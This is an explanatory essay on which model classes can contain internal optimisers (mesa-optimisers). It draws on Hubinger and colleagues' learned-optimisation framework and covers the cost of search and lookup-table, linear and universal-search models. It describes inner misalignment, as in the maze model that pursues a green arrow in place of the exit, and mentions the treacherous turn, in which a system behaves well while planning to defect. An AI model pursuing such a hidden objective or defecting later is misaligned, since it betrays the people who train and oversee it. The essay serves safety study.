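# Which hypothesis spaces can contain optimisers: from linear models and decision trees to Turing-complete networks and Solomonoff induction

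## What an optimiser is, and what it means for a hypothesis space to contain one

A learning algorithm picks one model from a set of candidates, called its hypothesis space or model class, according to how well each scores on training data. Some hypothesis spaces contain only very simple models, such as straight lines, while others contain every program a computer could run. Some of those programs run their own search on each input and return whichever output best meets a goal stored inside them. Such a model is an optimiser, and its goal may be one that nobody chose. People often assume that simple classes cannot contain optimisers and that universal classes, which can express any computation, must. Whether this is right depends first on what counts as an optimiser.

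Suppose a letting agent has records of the floor area and monthly rent of a hundred flats, and wants a formula that predicts rent from area. She decides to consider only straight lines, rent = a × area + b, so her hypothesis space is the set of all pairs (a, b). Her learning algorithm starts with one pair, makes small changes to it, keeps those that reduce the squared error on the records, and stops when no small change helps. If it stops at a = 12 and b = 300, that pair is the model. The algorithm searched during training, but using the model takes only one multiplication and one addition. If she had let the algorithm choose among all Python programs of up to a thousand characters, the hypothesis space would have included the same formula, and also programs that plan routes or play board games by looking ahead.

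### Models that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimiser. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies) for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through parameter settings, and planning programs qualify too. When a learning algorithm (the base optimiser) returns a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is called a mesa-optimiser, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta", or one level down. The base objective is the criterion that the training process applies to models, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that the model applies in its own search.

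Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as their standard example of something that has been optimised but is not an optimiser. The cap runs no algorithm. Its designer searched through possible stoppers and chose this one, though someone who looked only at how reliably it keeps water in the bottle could describe it as pursuing that end. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which are tuned for low error by training but generally do no optimising themselves.

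*An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* restates the definition so that it applies to hypothesis spaces. A hypothesis space H contains an optimiser if it includes a model h whose computation on an input x involves searching a second space for elements that score highly on a second objective. This second search happens every time h is used, whereas the search over H happens during training. One such h is enough, whether or not training would ever find it.

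A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the online version of the paper's second part, objected that many such models would contain an optimiser without being one. A policy might use the same search machinery to predict other agents' actions and to plan its own, in which case the policy is the part that decides how to use the machinery. This distinction matters a good deal for identifying the whole model's objective. But a hypothesis class has room for search if a model in it can run a search anywhere between input and output.

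Whether a model contains an optimiser matters because training scores only the model's outputs, so any internal objective that leads to good outputs on the training data passes. Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), gave the example of a model trained on small mazes, with a reward for reaching the end and a green arrow that marks the end of every maze. The developers then deploy it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. The model may fail to solve them, solve them and go to the end, or solve them just as skilfully but go to the arrow. Training cannot distinguish the last two objectives, because the arrow was always at the end of the training mazes. The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is the task of closing the gap between the objective used in training and the objective inside the model. They also worry that programmers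 who never wanted an optimiser could end up with one.

### Three tests on five objects

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of optimisation. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its agenda, lists finding an exact definition as one of the group's core problems. Hubinger and colleagues use a structural test, which judges whether a system is an optimiser by the algorithm it runs, regardless of its outward behaviour.

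Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead proposed a behavioural test that applies to a whole physical system, without first dividing it into an optimiser and a thing being optimised. The system counts as optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley and a growing tree both pass. A satellite fails because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

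Demski (2019) wrote *Selection vs Control* in direct response to the mesa-optimiser paper, arguing that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process generates candidates, gets feedback on the quality of each, and tries again; only the final choice counts. A control process gets only one run, as when a heat-seeking missile follows a single path and every correction along it matters. Demski described these as loose clusters, without formal definitions, and was still somewhat confused at the end of the essay about where the line between them falls.

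Applying all three tests to the same objects shows the differences: a bottle cap, a thermostat, a table that lists a perfect move for every tic-tac-toe position, a single step of gradient descent, and a program that chooses moves by tree search (playing out possible continuations and comparing where they lead). Flint and Demski discuss some of these themselves. The other entries come from applying their definitions to cases they did not discuss.

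| Object | Structural test | Behavioural test | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | No: a stored target but no search | Yes, taken together with the room | Control |
| Table of perfect tic-tac-toe moves | No | Yes, weakly, during a game | Control |
| One gradient-descent step | Borderline | No, though the repeated loop passes | One move within a selection process |
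| Tree search | Yes | Yes, during a game | Control, with selection inside |

The bottle cap fails every test. In Flint's terms, its target set is no smaller than its basin, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The tests first disagree about the thermostat. If someone opens a window, the heating brings the room back to temperature, so the heated room is an optimising system on Flint's account. Demski points out that real thermostats even store the target temperature. But a thermostat doesn't compare candidates, since it simply switches the heating on when the reading is low.

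Gradient descent improves an estimate by repeatedly moving it a little way down the slope of an objective. Flint's example finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2), with each step moving the estimate by 0.001 times the slope. Starting from 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. Starting from 1.2, the next estimate is about 1.203. A single step takes different starting points to different estimates, so it fails the behavioural test. When the step is repeated in a loop, the estimates converge on 1.41421... Overwriting the current estimate halfway through with another moderate positive number delays convergence but doesn't change the result.

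It is less clear whether one step meets the structural definition. The objective is present through its slope, which shows the direction in which nearby alternatives are better, but the step doesn't score any alternatives against each other. Hubinger and colleagues treat the full loop as a search, and their definition sets no minimum number of rounds. A model that performs two or three such steps on each input is an optimiser to a degree.

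The most important comparison is between the table and the tree search. Given the same tic-tac-toe positions, both return perfect moves (the same ones, if they break ties alike), so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. Under the structural test, only the tree search is an optimiser. Flint's framework also distinguishes them, but only after examining their internals, by what Flint calls retargetability, which means that a tiny change to the system leaves it just as effective at reaching a different target. Flipping one sign in the tree search's scoring rule makes it play to lose as skilfully as it played to win, whereas getting the same result from the table requires rewriting it entry by entry.

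### Why the structural test fits the question

On AXRP, Hubinger defended the structural definition by appealing to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some models over others that fit the training data equally well. Estimating how likely training is to produce an optimiser requires knowing how simple an optimiser is by the learner's standards, and that depends on its internal structure. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a behavioural definition ought to be easier to reason about, because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and researchers can say very little about the internals of neural networks. Hubinger replied that a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can act identically throughout training and then diverge on new inputs. If their training behaviour is identical, something other than behaviour must determine which one training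 produces.

That reply concerns which model a learner picks. A simpler argument addresses the prior question of what a class contains. Under a behavioural test, whether a class contains an optimiser depends only on which input-output functions it can express, and the tic-tac-toe table already passes. Simple classes would then routinely contain optimisers, and the test would not distinguish storing answers from working them out.

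The structural test has to apply to the steps a model carries out, not to how its output could be described. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* points out that anyone can rewrite any input-output mapping as a search for the minimum of an internal "energy" function. For instance, the letting agent's formula gives the value of y that minimises (y − 12 × area − 300)², but the model still just multiplies once and adds once. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that, if we infer objectives from behaviour, even a brick perfectly optimises the objective "1 for doing what this brick does, 0 otherwise".

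The structural definition also excludes some systems that people have reason to fear. Demski gives the example of a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and computes its corrections from explicit formulae. If it never compares plans, it is not an optimiser in the structural sense. Demski thought that a powerful controller without any search might be severely misaligned, though not through a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it plans to defect later. Finding that a class contains no structural optimisers therefore rules out one source of danger but not others. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their real concern is coherent but unsafe objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for those.

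### Whether learned systems divide into a goal and a search

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the definition in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. He expected training to produce systems with broad capabilities that carry over to unfamiliar domains, but he doubted that these systems would divide neatly into an objective and a set of capabilities that serve it. Without that division, there may be no single objective that the system pursues on new inputs, which would weaken the argument that a capable search could serve the wrong goal. He gave the example of people, who are often unsure what they want and change their minds about it.

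He also held that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. He thought that a very large bundle of learned rules would play chess well with enough capacity and training, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might already do so with its built-in tree search switched off. One of the paper's authors replied that he believed AlphaZero without the tree search was at about International Master level, short of superhuman, and that its network probably did some searching internally. The author thought that heuristics perform fairly well in a varied environment, but that some optimisation does better and more optimisation does better still.

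Another commenter proposed a task on which heuristics seem not to help. A player starts with a random string and, on each of ten turns, appends A or B. The game then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version with no known exploitable pattern. The player wins if the final string begins with the bit 1. About half of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves win, and the only known way to do better than chance is to try some out. Shah agreed and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he said he could not yet define.

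The case that search improves performance was the stronger one, at least for tasks like the hash game. But this does little to weaken Shah's main point, because a model can benefit from search without having a single objective that governs everything it does. It might run several small searches, each for a local purpose. This possibility weakens the inference from "this model contains a search" to "this model has a goal", but whether a hypothesis class can contain a search is still a well-posed question.

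The probability that a system is an optimiser depends on the definition used. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah put about 70% on the first artificial general intelligence being a mesa-optimiser, if it arrives within two decades and by essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is too crude to do sophisticated learning on its own, so training would have to produce a model that does such learning itself. Doing such learning is a looser standard than running a search scored against a stored objective, so the 70% estimate does not apply to the stricter definition.

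### Measuring optimisation in bits

Optimisation also comes in amounts. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one achieved, and asking how unlikely a random draw would be to do as well:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

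Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimisation, and picking the fourth best takes log₂ (1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates left. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation this way. For a training run, a commenter on their work suggested using the fraction of all parameter settings whose loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) is at or below the level reached.

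The number of bits depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution over outcomes, which one can read as what would happen if nobody acted. If the default already gave the best candidate a 50% chance, obtaining it would count as 1 bit of optimisation instead of 10.

Bits describe a result but not the process that produced it. Suppose a tic-tac-toe player opens in a corner. The opponent has eight possible replies, and only the centre avoids a forced loss, so choosing the centre is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether the table or the tree search produces the reply. The tree search narrows the options during the game, while for the table this happened earlier, when a person or a training process filled in the entry. Hubinger and colleagues describe these as two levels at which a system can use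 its optimisation power. The measure also leaves out effort, as one of Yudkowsky's readers complained, because it doesn't include the number of trials. A win at the hash game is worth 1 bit whether the player tried one sequence or all 1,024.

### Capacity, range and three separate questions

Much later discussion has blurred a distinction between capacity and "algorithmic range" that came up in a 2019 exchange over the mesa-optimiser paper. The online version listed a model's algorithmic range among the factors that make optimisers more likely. A commenter asked whether this was just capacity, the standard term for how rich a hypothesis space is, then gave a counterexample in which a learner that fills in a table has high capacity but a low algorithmic range. A co-author replied that the two ideas were basically the same, except that "range" emphasised the different sorts of general procedure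 a model could learn to implement. The paper switched to "model capacity" to avoid confusing machine learning researchers, while the online version kept "algorithmic range".

The commenter's distinction is worth keeping because it reconciles two claims by Hubinger and colleagues. They hold that a tabular model can never be a mesa-optimiser, and that larger capacity makes training more likely to find one, given an incentive to do so. Capacity usually means the range of input-output functions a class can express. A large enough table has the most capacity in this sense, because it can express every function on a finite set of inputs. But it has only one procedure, which is to find the row and return the entry. The two claims are therefore consistent only if "capacity" in the second means the range of procedures a class can carry out.

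The assumption about simple and universal classes combines three questions. Can the class represent the search process itself? Can it represent the behaviour that a search would produce without representing the search? If it can represent the search, would the learning algorithm select a model that searches?

No tic-tac-toe table runs an optimisation process, though some tables behave as if they did, so a learner restricted to tables has no optimiser of the first kind to select. Python programs of a few thousand characters include both a short program that searches the game tree and programs that play just as well from fixed rules, since, as Hubinger and colleagues note, simple rules are enough for perfect play. The training data don't favour either kind of program, so which one a learner returns depends on its inductive bias, such as how strongly it prefers short programs.

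## What internal search costs in program length, circuit size and time

A model can run a search only if the search fits inside it. Program length is the number of bits needed to write the search down. Circuit size is the number of elementary operations the search performs, and circuit depth is the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence. Running time follows size on an ordinary computer, which does one operation at a time, and depth on hardware that does many at once. A search that can be written as a short program may therefore still be too large or too deep for a small neural network.

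### Generating, scoring and keeping the best

Every search generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Scoring k candidates takes k times the work of scoring one, although parallel hardware can score them all in the time it takes to score one. Keeping the best takes k − 1 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one candidate and only one can remain. A knockout tournament pairs off the remaining candidates in each round, so it takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up. For example, 1,024 candidates need 1,023 comparisons in 10 rounds.

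Picking the best of 1,024 candidates is 10 bits of optimisation, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons does it in 10 rounds. An eleventh bit would add only one round but double the number of candidates to score. Blind search therefore needs a shallow but large circuit. The depth need not grow at all if the circuit compares every pair of candidates at once and then picks the one that beat all the others. For 1,024 candidates, this takes 523,776 comparisons and gates that can read 1,023 inputs in a single step.

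Games take more computation because candidates multiply with every move. If each player has b moves, looking d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) produces b^d final positions, or leaves. With 30 moves and 4 plies, that is 810,000 leaves. The program then works back up the tree, taking the best of 30 on its own turns and the worst of 30 on its opponent's, which adds 809,999 comparisons in 20 rounds. Looking two plies further adds only 10 rounds but raises the number of leaves to 729 million. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can no longer affect the result. It cuts the 810,000 leaves to 1,799 if the program tries the best moves first, but saves nothing with the worst ordering.

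Pomona College's course slides *lecture21 adversarial search* put a full search of chess at about 35¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵⁴) lines of play, but the number of legal positions at only 10⁴⁰, since many lines lead to the same position. A complete table of best moves would therefore be far smaller than a complete search tree, though still much too large to store. Practical chess programs avoid both by searching a limited number of plies and estimating the score of the positions reached.

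Gradient-based search can need far fewer steps than trying candidates one by one. In the earlier example of the square root of two, using steps of 0.05 times the slope instead of 0.001 times moves the estimate from 1 to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and brings it within 0.00004 of the answer after seven steps. Guaranteeing the same accuracy by trying evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 2 would take 12,500 candidates. The advantage grows with the number of variables, because computing the slope in every direction at once takes only a small multiple of the time needed to compute the objective.

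Gradient descent only works if the objective is differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly enough to have a slope. An objective such as whether a move gives checkmate has no useful slope. The steps must also run in order, because each starts from the result of the last. A tree search can run largely in parallel if the model is wide enough, whereas gradient descent needs less width but more sequential steps.

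### Short to write or quick to run

A search program is usually shorter than a table of stored answers, but it takes longer to produce an answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* illustrates this with a learned algorithm that has to output a path through a maze. The paper gives no figures, so suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions, each with three ways forward, and the correct turns follow no pattern. Each turn takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits to store, so the route takes about 15,850 bits.

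The alternative is a program that finds the route. Breadth-first search visits every cell one step from the entrance, then every cell two steps away, and so on, recording for each new cell which one it came from. When it reaches the exit, it follows these records back to the start. A Python version fits into 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at eight bits per character. That is shorter than the stored route for any path of more than about 1,500 turns, and the program doesn't get longer as the maze grows.

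The search program takes longer to run, though. In a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, reading out the stored route takes 10,000 steps, whereas breadth-first search may visit all one million cells and needs memory to record them. For a hundred such mazes, the stored routes take up nearly 1.6 million bits, but the same 2,400-bit search program solves them all. This is the sense in which the 2019 paper calls a mesa-optimiser a highly compressed version of its own policy. A learner that favours short programs might return a general maze solver after training on a single maze.

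The program is so short partly because mazes have simple rules. Any search has to work out which options are available, what each would lead to and how good that would be. In a maze this takes a line or two of code. A program that plans treatment for a hospital patient needs a model of how the body responds to drugs, which could be many thousands of times longer than the search loop. In that case, search compresses the policy only if the model is shorter than a list of good responses.

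The compression argument also assumes that running time doesn't matter. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that when a model has a fixed amount of computation and memory, search uses up resources that could have gone into running a better policy directly. The best program within those limits may well be a loose collection of heuristics. The essay applies this conclusion only to inner search, not to other kinds of inner optimisation such as gradient descent. This fits the estimates above, since a few gradient steps can take much less computation than trying thousands of candidates.

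### Which tasks fit in which complexity class

Complexity theory sorts tasks by how the computing resources they need grow with n, the length of the input. Its standard classes mostly contain yes-or-no questions, but optimisation tasks are easy to convert into such questions. To find the shortest tour of some cities, for example, one can ask whether a tour shorter than a given length exists, then repeat the question with different lengths. "Polynomial" in the table below means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

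| Class | What it allows | Standard search or optimisation task |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size | Picking the highest score from a written list |
| L | Working memory of about log n bits | Is there a route through a maze whose passages all run both ways? |
| NL | The same memory, plus lucky guesses | The same question for a maze with one-way doors |
| P | Polynomial time | Linear programming: choosing quantities to maximise a weighted total under linear limits |
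| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Satisfiability: can some choice of true and false values make a logical formula true? |

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) fully defines TC0. TC0 circuits have fixed depth, meaning that the number of layers does not grow with the input's length. They may use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. The all-pairs method of finding the best candidate fits this definition. Researchers often use TC0 to describe the limits of transformers.

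L limits memory to a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to remember a few places in the input. In a maze of a million cells, naming one cell takes 20 bits. Breadth-first search needs far more memory because it records every visited cell, but a slower method solves two-way mazes within the limit. No such method is known for mazes with one-way doors. NL allows the machine to guess which door to take at each junction, and the answer counts as yes if any series of guesses would reach the exit. *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) notes that the one-way maze problem is complete for NL, which means that every other problem in NL reduces to it.

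Linear programming is similarly complete for P. A way to solve it in very few sequential steps would let us solve every problem in P that way, so most researchers think it is inherently sequential. Satisfiability is complete for NP. A formula with 30 variables has about 1.07 billion assignments, and each extra variable doubles the number. Checking an assignment is quick, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to find one that satisfies the formula in polynomial time.

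TC0 is contained in L, L in NL, NL in P, and P in NP. Nobody has proved that any neighbouring pair of these classes differs. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) points out that even TC0 and P have not been proved different, though most researchers believe they are. If TC0 is smaller than L, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve two-way mazes of every size.

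Mathematicians have proved separations between some weaker classes and between some classes that are further apart. TC0 circuits without majority gates form a weaker class called AC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) cites the proof that AC0 cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. P is also strictly smaller than the class of tasks solvable in exponential time. Finding a perfect strategy for chess on an N × N board is among the hardest tasks in that larger class, so no polynomial-time program can do it, with or without search.

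Recent claims may change some of this. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three variables per clause) must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis and a long-standing sceptic are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. If the claims hold up, exact search for such problems would take less time, but not necessarily polynomial time. In November both companies published proofs that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Software has checked the proofs' logical steps, but no human mathematician had checked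 Anthropic's proof, according to company documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Neither result would settle whether P equals NP.

These classes describe how the required resources grow with input size, so they don't limit a model's ability to run a search of one fixed size. A circuit that picks the best of 1,024 candidates has a fixed size and depth, and a large enough network can contain it whether or not TC0 equals P. The hardness results also concern methods that are always right, whereas an optimiser in the structural sense only has to look for candidates that score well.

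A tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, described in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, shows how large the gap between these two standards can be. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units in March 2003. Researchers took another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter tour existed. A model that returned Helsgaun's tour after a limited search, without proof, would still be an optimiser. If P is not NP, a polynomial-time model cannot always find the best tour, but it can still search for a good one.

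### The SHA-256 game

The cost of search would matter much less if models could always replace search with heuristics. They seem unable to do so in the hash game from the 2019 discussion, where players add A or B to a string and SHA-256 hashes the string after each of ten turns. How convincing this example is depends on the starting string.

The commenter who proposed the game began with a two-player version that always starts from an empty string. The first player wins if the final string begins with the bit 1. Since the start never changes, whoever can force a win can memorise the winning strategy. If that is the first player, the strategy consists of one opening move, a reply to each of the opponent's 2 possible moves, and replies to the 4, 8 and 16 sequences that may follow. At one bit per move, this takes 31 bits. If it is the second player, the strategy takes 62 bits. A program that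 searched for the winning moves would be longer than either, even in a language with SHA-256 built in.

If the start is random, however, no table can cover all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible 256-bit strings. In the one-player version, about half of all sequences win, so a player who tries sequences until one works needs two tries on average, and fails ten times in a row from only about one start in a thousand. The one-player game therefore requires only a small amount of search.

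The two-player version requires more. Cohen's *Purely tactical games* analyses a very similar game with 64 moves per side and notes that the chance of a forced win usually shifts rapidly towards one player as the game gets longer. We can see why in the ten-turn game. At the last move, the second player needs only one of two possible hashes to begin with 0, so the first player is safe only if both begin with 1, which has a chance of 1 in 4. One move earlier, the first player needs only one of two such safe positions, which has a chance of 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44%. Over all five pairs of moves, the first player's chance of a forced win falls to about 2%. The second player can therefore force a win from about 98% of random starts, but may need to look through hundreds of final positions to find the right reply.

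This is good evidence that heuristics can't replace search on every task, but it depends on SHA-256 having no exploitable pattern, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Rohin Shah, who had argued that heuristics might be enough, said later in the same discussion that he wouldn't be surprised if a neural network did somewhat better than chance even without memorising the answers. Unless the network computed hashes itself, that would mean it had found a weakness in SHA-256.

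The game is much weaker evidence about realistic tasks. SHA-256 was designed so that similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, so a player learns nothing from one string that helps with the next. In chess or route planning, similar positions and routes tend to have similar values, so a model can use what it learned from earlier cases. A small amount of structure can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. Satisfiability is NP-complete when clauses may contain three variables, but it is in NL when they contain at most two. The hash game doesn't show how much of the structure in ordinary tasks a trained model can exploit, which is an empirical question.

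### Levin's universal search

The trade-off between length and time is most extreme in universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces a solution that passes the check.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes Levin search as a series of rounds with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. In a round with a budget of t steps, a program of l bits runs for t ÷ 2^l steps. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the budget, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Because no program's code is the beginning of another's, these shares add up to at most 1, so each round takes at most t steps. All the rounds up to a budget of T together take fewer than 2T steps.

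Suppose the best program for the problem has length l and takes t* steps, including the check. It finishes when its share of the budget reaches t*, which happens at T = 2^l × t*. If the budget lands exactly on this T, the whole search takes fewer than 2^(l+1) × t* steps. Because the budget doubles each round, it may overshoot T, which can increase this bound by up to a factor of two.

The factor 2^(l+1) stays the same however large the problem gets, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. In practice the constant is enormous. If the best program were 100 bits long and took a millisecond, universal search could take around 80 billion billion years to finish. Yet the search needs only a few lines of code, apart from the checker and a way to run programs. A hypothesis space that allows programs of that length and sets no time limit therefore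 contains a general-purpose optimiser. With a time limit, the space may still contain it, but it will rarely find anything.

Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, measures the difficulty of a solution as the length in bits of a program that produces it, plus the logarithm of the time that program takes. Universal search covers every solution of difficulty up to k in about 2^k steps. A trillion steps is about 2⁴⁰, enough to reach a 20-bit program that runs for a million steps or a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand, but far too few to reach the 2,400-bit maze solver.

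Levin is less pessimistic than most about the constant factor in universal search. Each wasted bit in a program doubles the search time, so the constant depends heavily on how concisely the language expresses useful programs. He suspects that human brains contain a fairly efficient universal method of guessing, because they evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he calls this only a feeling. Whether the constant has to be large is an open problem.

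Universal search can run faster if it builds on earlier solutions, because a new program can then refer to an old one instead of spelling it out. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes experiments in which this kind of reuse made the search 1,000 times faster, which by Levin's measure is equivalent to making the program about ten bits shorter.

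## Linear models, lookup tables and decision trees

Universal search needs a model that can run other programs, whereas linear models, lookup tables and decision trees each handle every input with the same simple kind of computation. These classes are therefore the most likely to be too simple to contain an optimiser.

### What a linear model cannot compute

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the input. With 100 inputs and one output, a prediction takes 100 multiplications and 99 additions. Many linear models also add a constant, as the letting agent's rent formula does.

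No linear model, with or without a constant term, can return the larger of any two numbers. If f is such a model, f(1,0) + f(0,1) must equal f(1,1) + f(0,0), because both sides include each weight once and any constant twice. But max(1,0) + max(0,1) = 2, while max(1,1) + max(0,0) = 1.

A linear model can't compute which of two numbers is larger either. Suppose it should output 1 if the first number is larger and 0 if the second is. Raising the first number from 1 to 3 while the second stays at 0 must leave the output at 1, so the weight on the first number has to be zero. The weight on the second number has to be zero for the same reason, so the model gives the same output for every pair of numbers.

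Any search that scores several candidates and keeps the best needs comparisons like these, so a linear model can't implement it. But some optimisation problems can be solved without comparisons.

### Exact minimisers from a single matrix

Suppose we want to find the x that minimises ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where b is the input and A is a fixed symmetric matrix that makes the objective bowl-shaped. The slope of the objective is Ax − b, which is zero at the bottom of the bowl, so the answer is x = A⁻¹b. Once someone has computed A⁻¹, solving for each new b only requires multiplying it by A⁻¹, which is a linear map.

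For example, let A have 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let b = (2, 4). The objective is x₁² + 2x₂² − 2x₁ − 4x₂. Multiplying b by A⁻¹ halves its first entry and quarters its second, which gives the minimiser x = (1, 1), where the objective is −3. Moving x₁ to 1.1 raises the objective to −2.99. If b changes to (6, 2), the same halving and quartering give the new minimiser, (3, 0.5).

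This works only because A is fixed. With a single variable, the minimiser is b/a. Doubling both a and b leaves this unchanged but would double a linear model's output. A linear model also fails if x is constrained to be at most 1, because the minimiser is then the smaller of b/a and 1, and finding it requires a comparison.

Fitting a line by least squares is also a linear calculation when the inputs are fixed and only the measured outputs change. If the letting agent tracks three flats of 40, 50 and 60 square metres, the best-fitting slope is (r₃ − r₁)/20, where r₁ and r₃ are the rents of the smallest and largest flats, and the constant is the average rent minus 50 times the slope. Rents of 780, 900 and 1,020 give a slope of 12 and a constant of 300, as in the earlier example. If next year's rents are 800, 920 and 1,100, the slope is 15 and the constant 190. Lee (2026), in *Optimization,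 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the general formula, in which one fixed matrix maps any set of measurements to the closest values the model can produce. A linear model can therefore fit the agent's line without the trial and adjustment her learning algorithm used, as long as the flats stay the same.

Engineers use a similar result to control machines. In linear-quadratic control, the next state of a system is a linear function of its current state and the control applied, and the cost is the sum of squared deviations from a target and squared control effort. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the best policy over an infinite horizon as u = −Kx, where x is the state, u is the control and K is a fixed matrix found by solving the Riccati equation.

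In the simplest case, the state is one number, the next state is x + u, and each step adds a penalty of x² + u². The Riccati equation reduces to M² = M + 1, so M is about 1.618 and K = M/(1 + M) is about 0.618. Starting from 10, the controller applies −6.18 and the state falls to 3.82, then to 1.46 and 0.56. The total penalty is about 161.8, and no other sequence of controls achieves a lower total, even though the controller does only one multiplication per step.

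Linear controllers can also do well on tasks that don't have this form. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies to make simulated robots walk and run. Their method matched the best sample efficiency of the time and used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. It searched for good policies by randomly perturbing the weights and seeing what worked better, but only during training.

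These linear models are not optimisers in the structural sense, because they don't search. The algebra that produces A⁻¹ or K solves the problem for all inputs at once, and the model then applies the solution without evaluating an objective function.

An objective can't always be inferred from the weights. Lee shows how to infer one for a controller that responds to position error with strength k and to velocity error with strength d. The implied penalty on velocity is proportional to d² − 2k. When k = 1, setting d = 2 gives a sensible, positive penalty. Setting d = 1 gives a negative penalty, which would reward speed, even though the controller still brings the system to rest.

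### Where the verdict on linear models stops

Several linear layers in a row are harder to classify. A step of gradient descent on the quadratic objective replaces x with x − s(Ax − b), where s is the step size, and this update is linear in x and b. Starting from (0, 0) with the example values and s = 0.25, the first three steps reach (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.875, 1). A network of three linear layers could carry out these steps in sequence, which would make it an optimiser to a degree. Multiplying the layers together gives a single matrix with the same outputs for every b but no intermediate steps, so the structural test classifies the two models differently.

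This conclusion also applies only to the linear part of the system. A linear model can return max(a, b) if that value is already one of its inputs, because a weight of 1 is enough. Developers often freeze a large trained network and train only a linear readout on its internal features. Only the readout varies across this hypothesis space, but every model in it includes the frozen network. If computing the features involves a search, every model runs that search.

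A search can also come after the linear model. Suppose a news site uses a linear model to score 1,024 articles for each reader and shows the one with the highest score. The model scores each article without comparing it to the others, but the code around it selects one article from 1,024, which applies 10 bits of optimisation to a learned objective. Anyone assessing such a system has to examine every step from input to action.

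### Lookup tables

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* claims that a tabular model "will never be a mesa-optimizer", which is correct under the paper's structural definition. The model only finds a row and returns its entry, and changing the entries doesn't change that procedure. Finding the row may involve a search, such as a binary search over an index, but it looks for a matching address rather than a good output.

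The claim applies to a table that learns each output independently. Training on one row does not affect the others, so a chess table trained on a million positions would still be blank for almost all the rest. A model that shares parameters between inputs can fill those gaps, but it is not a table in the paper's sense.

A complete table of best moves would play perfect chess without searching, but it would be even larger than the Pomona College slides suggest. Tromp estimates in *John's Chess Playground* that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, well above the slides' round figure of 10⁴⁰. The estimate comes from a random sample of two million positions, as he explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. For each one, he and his collaborators found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can.

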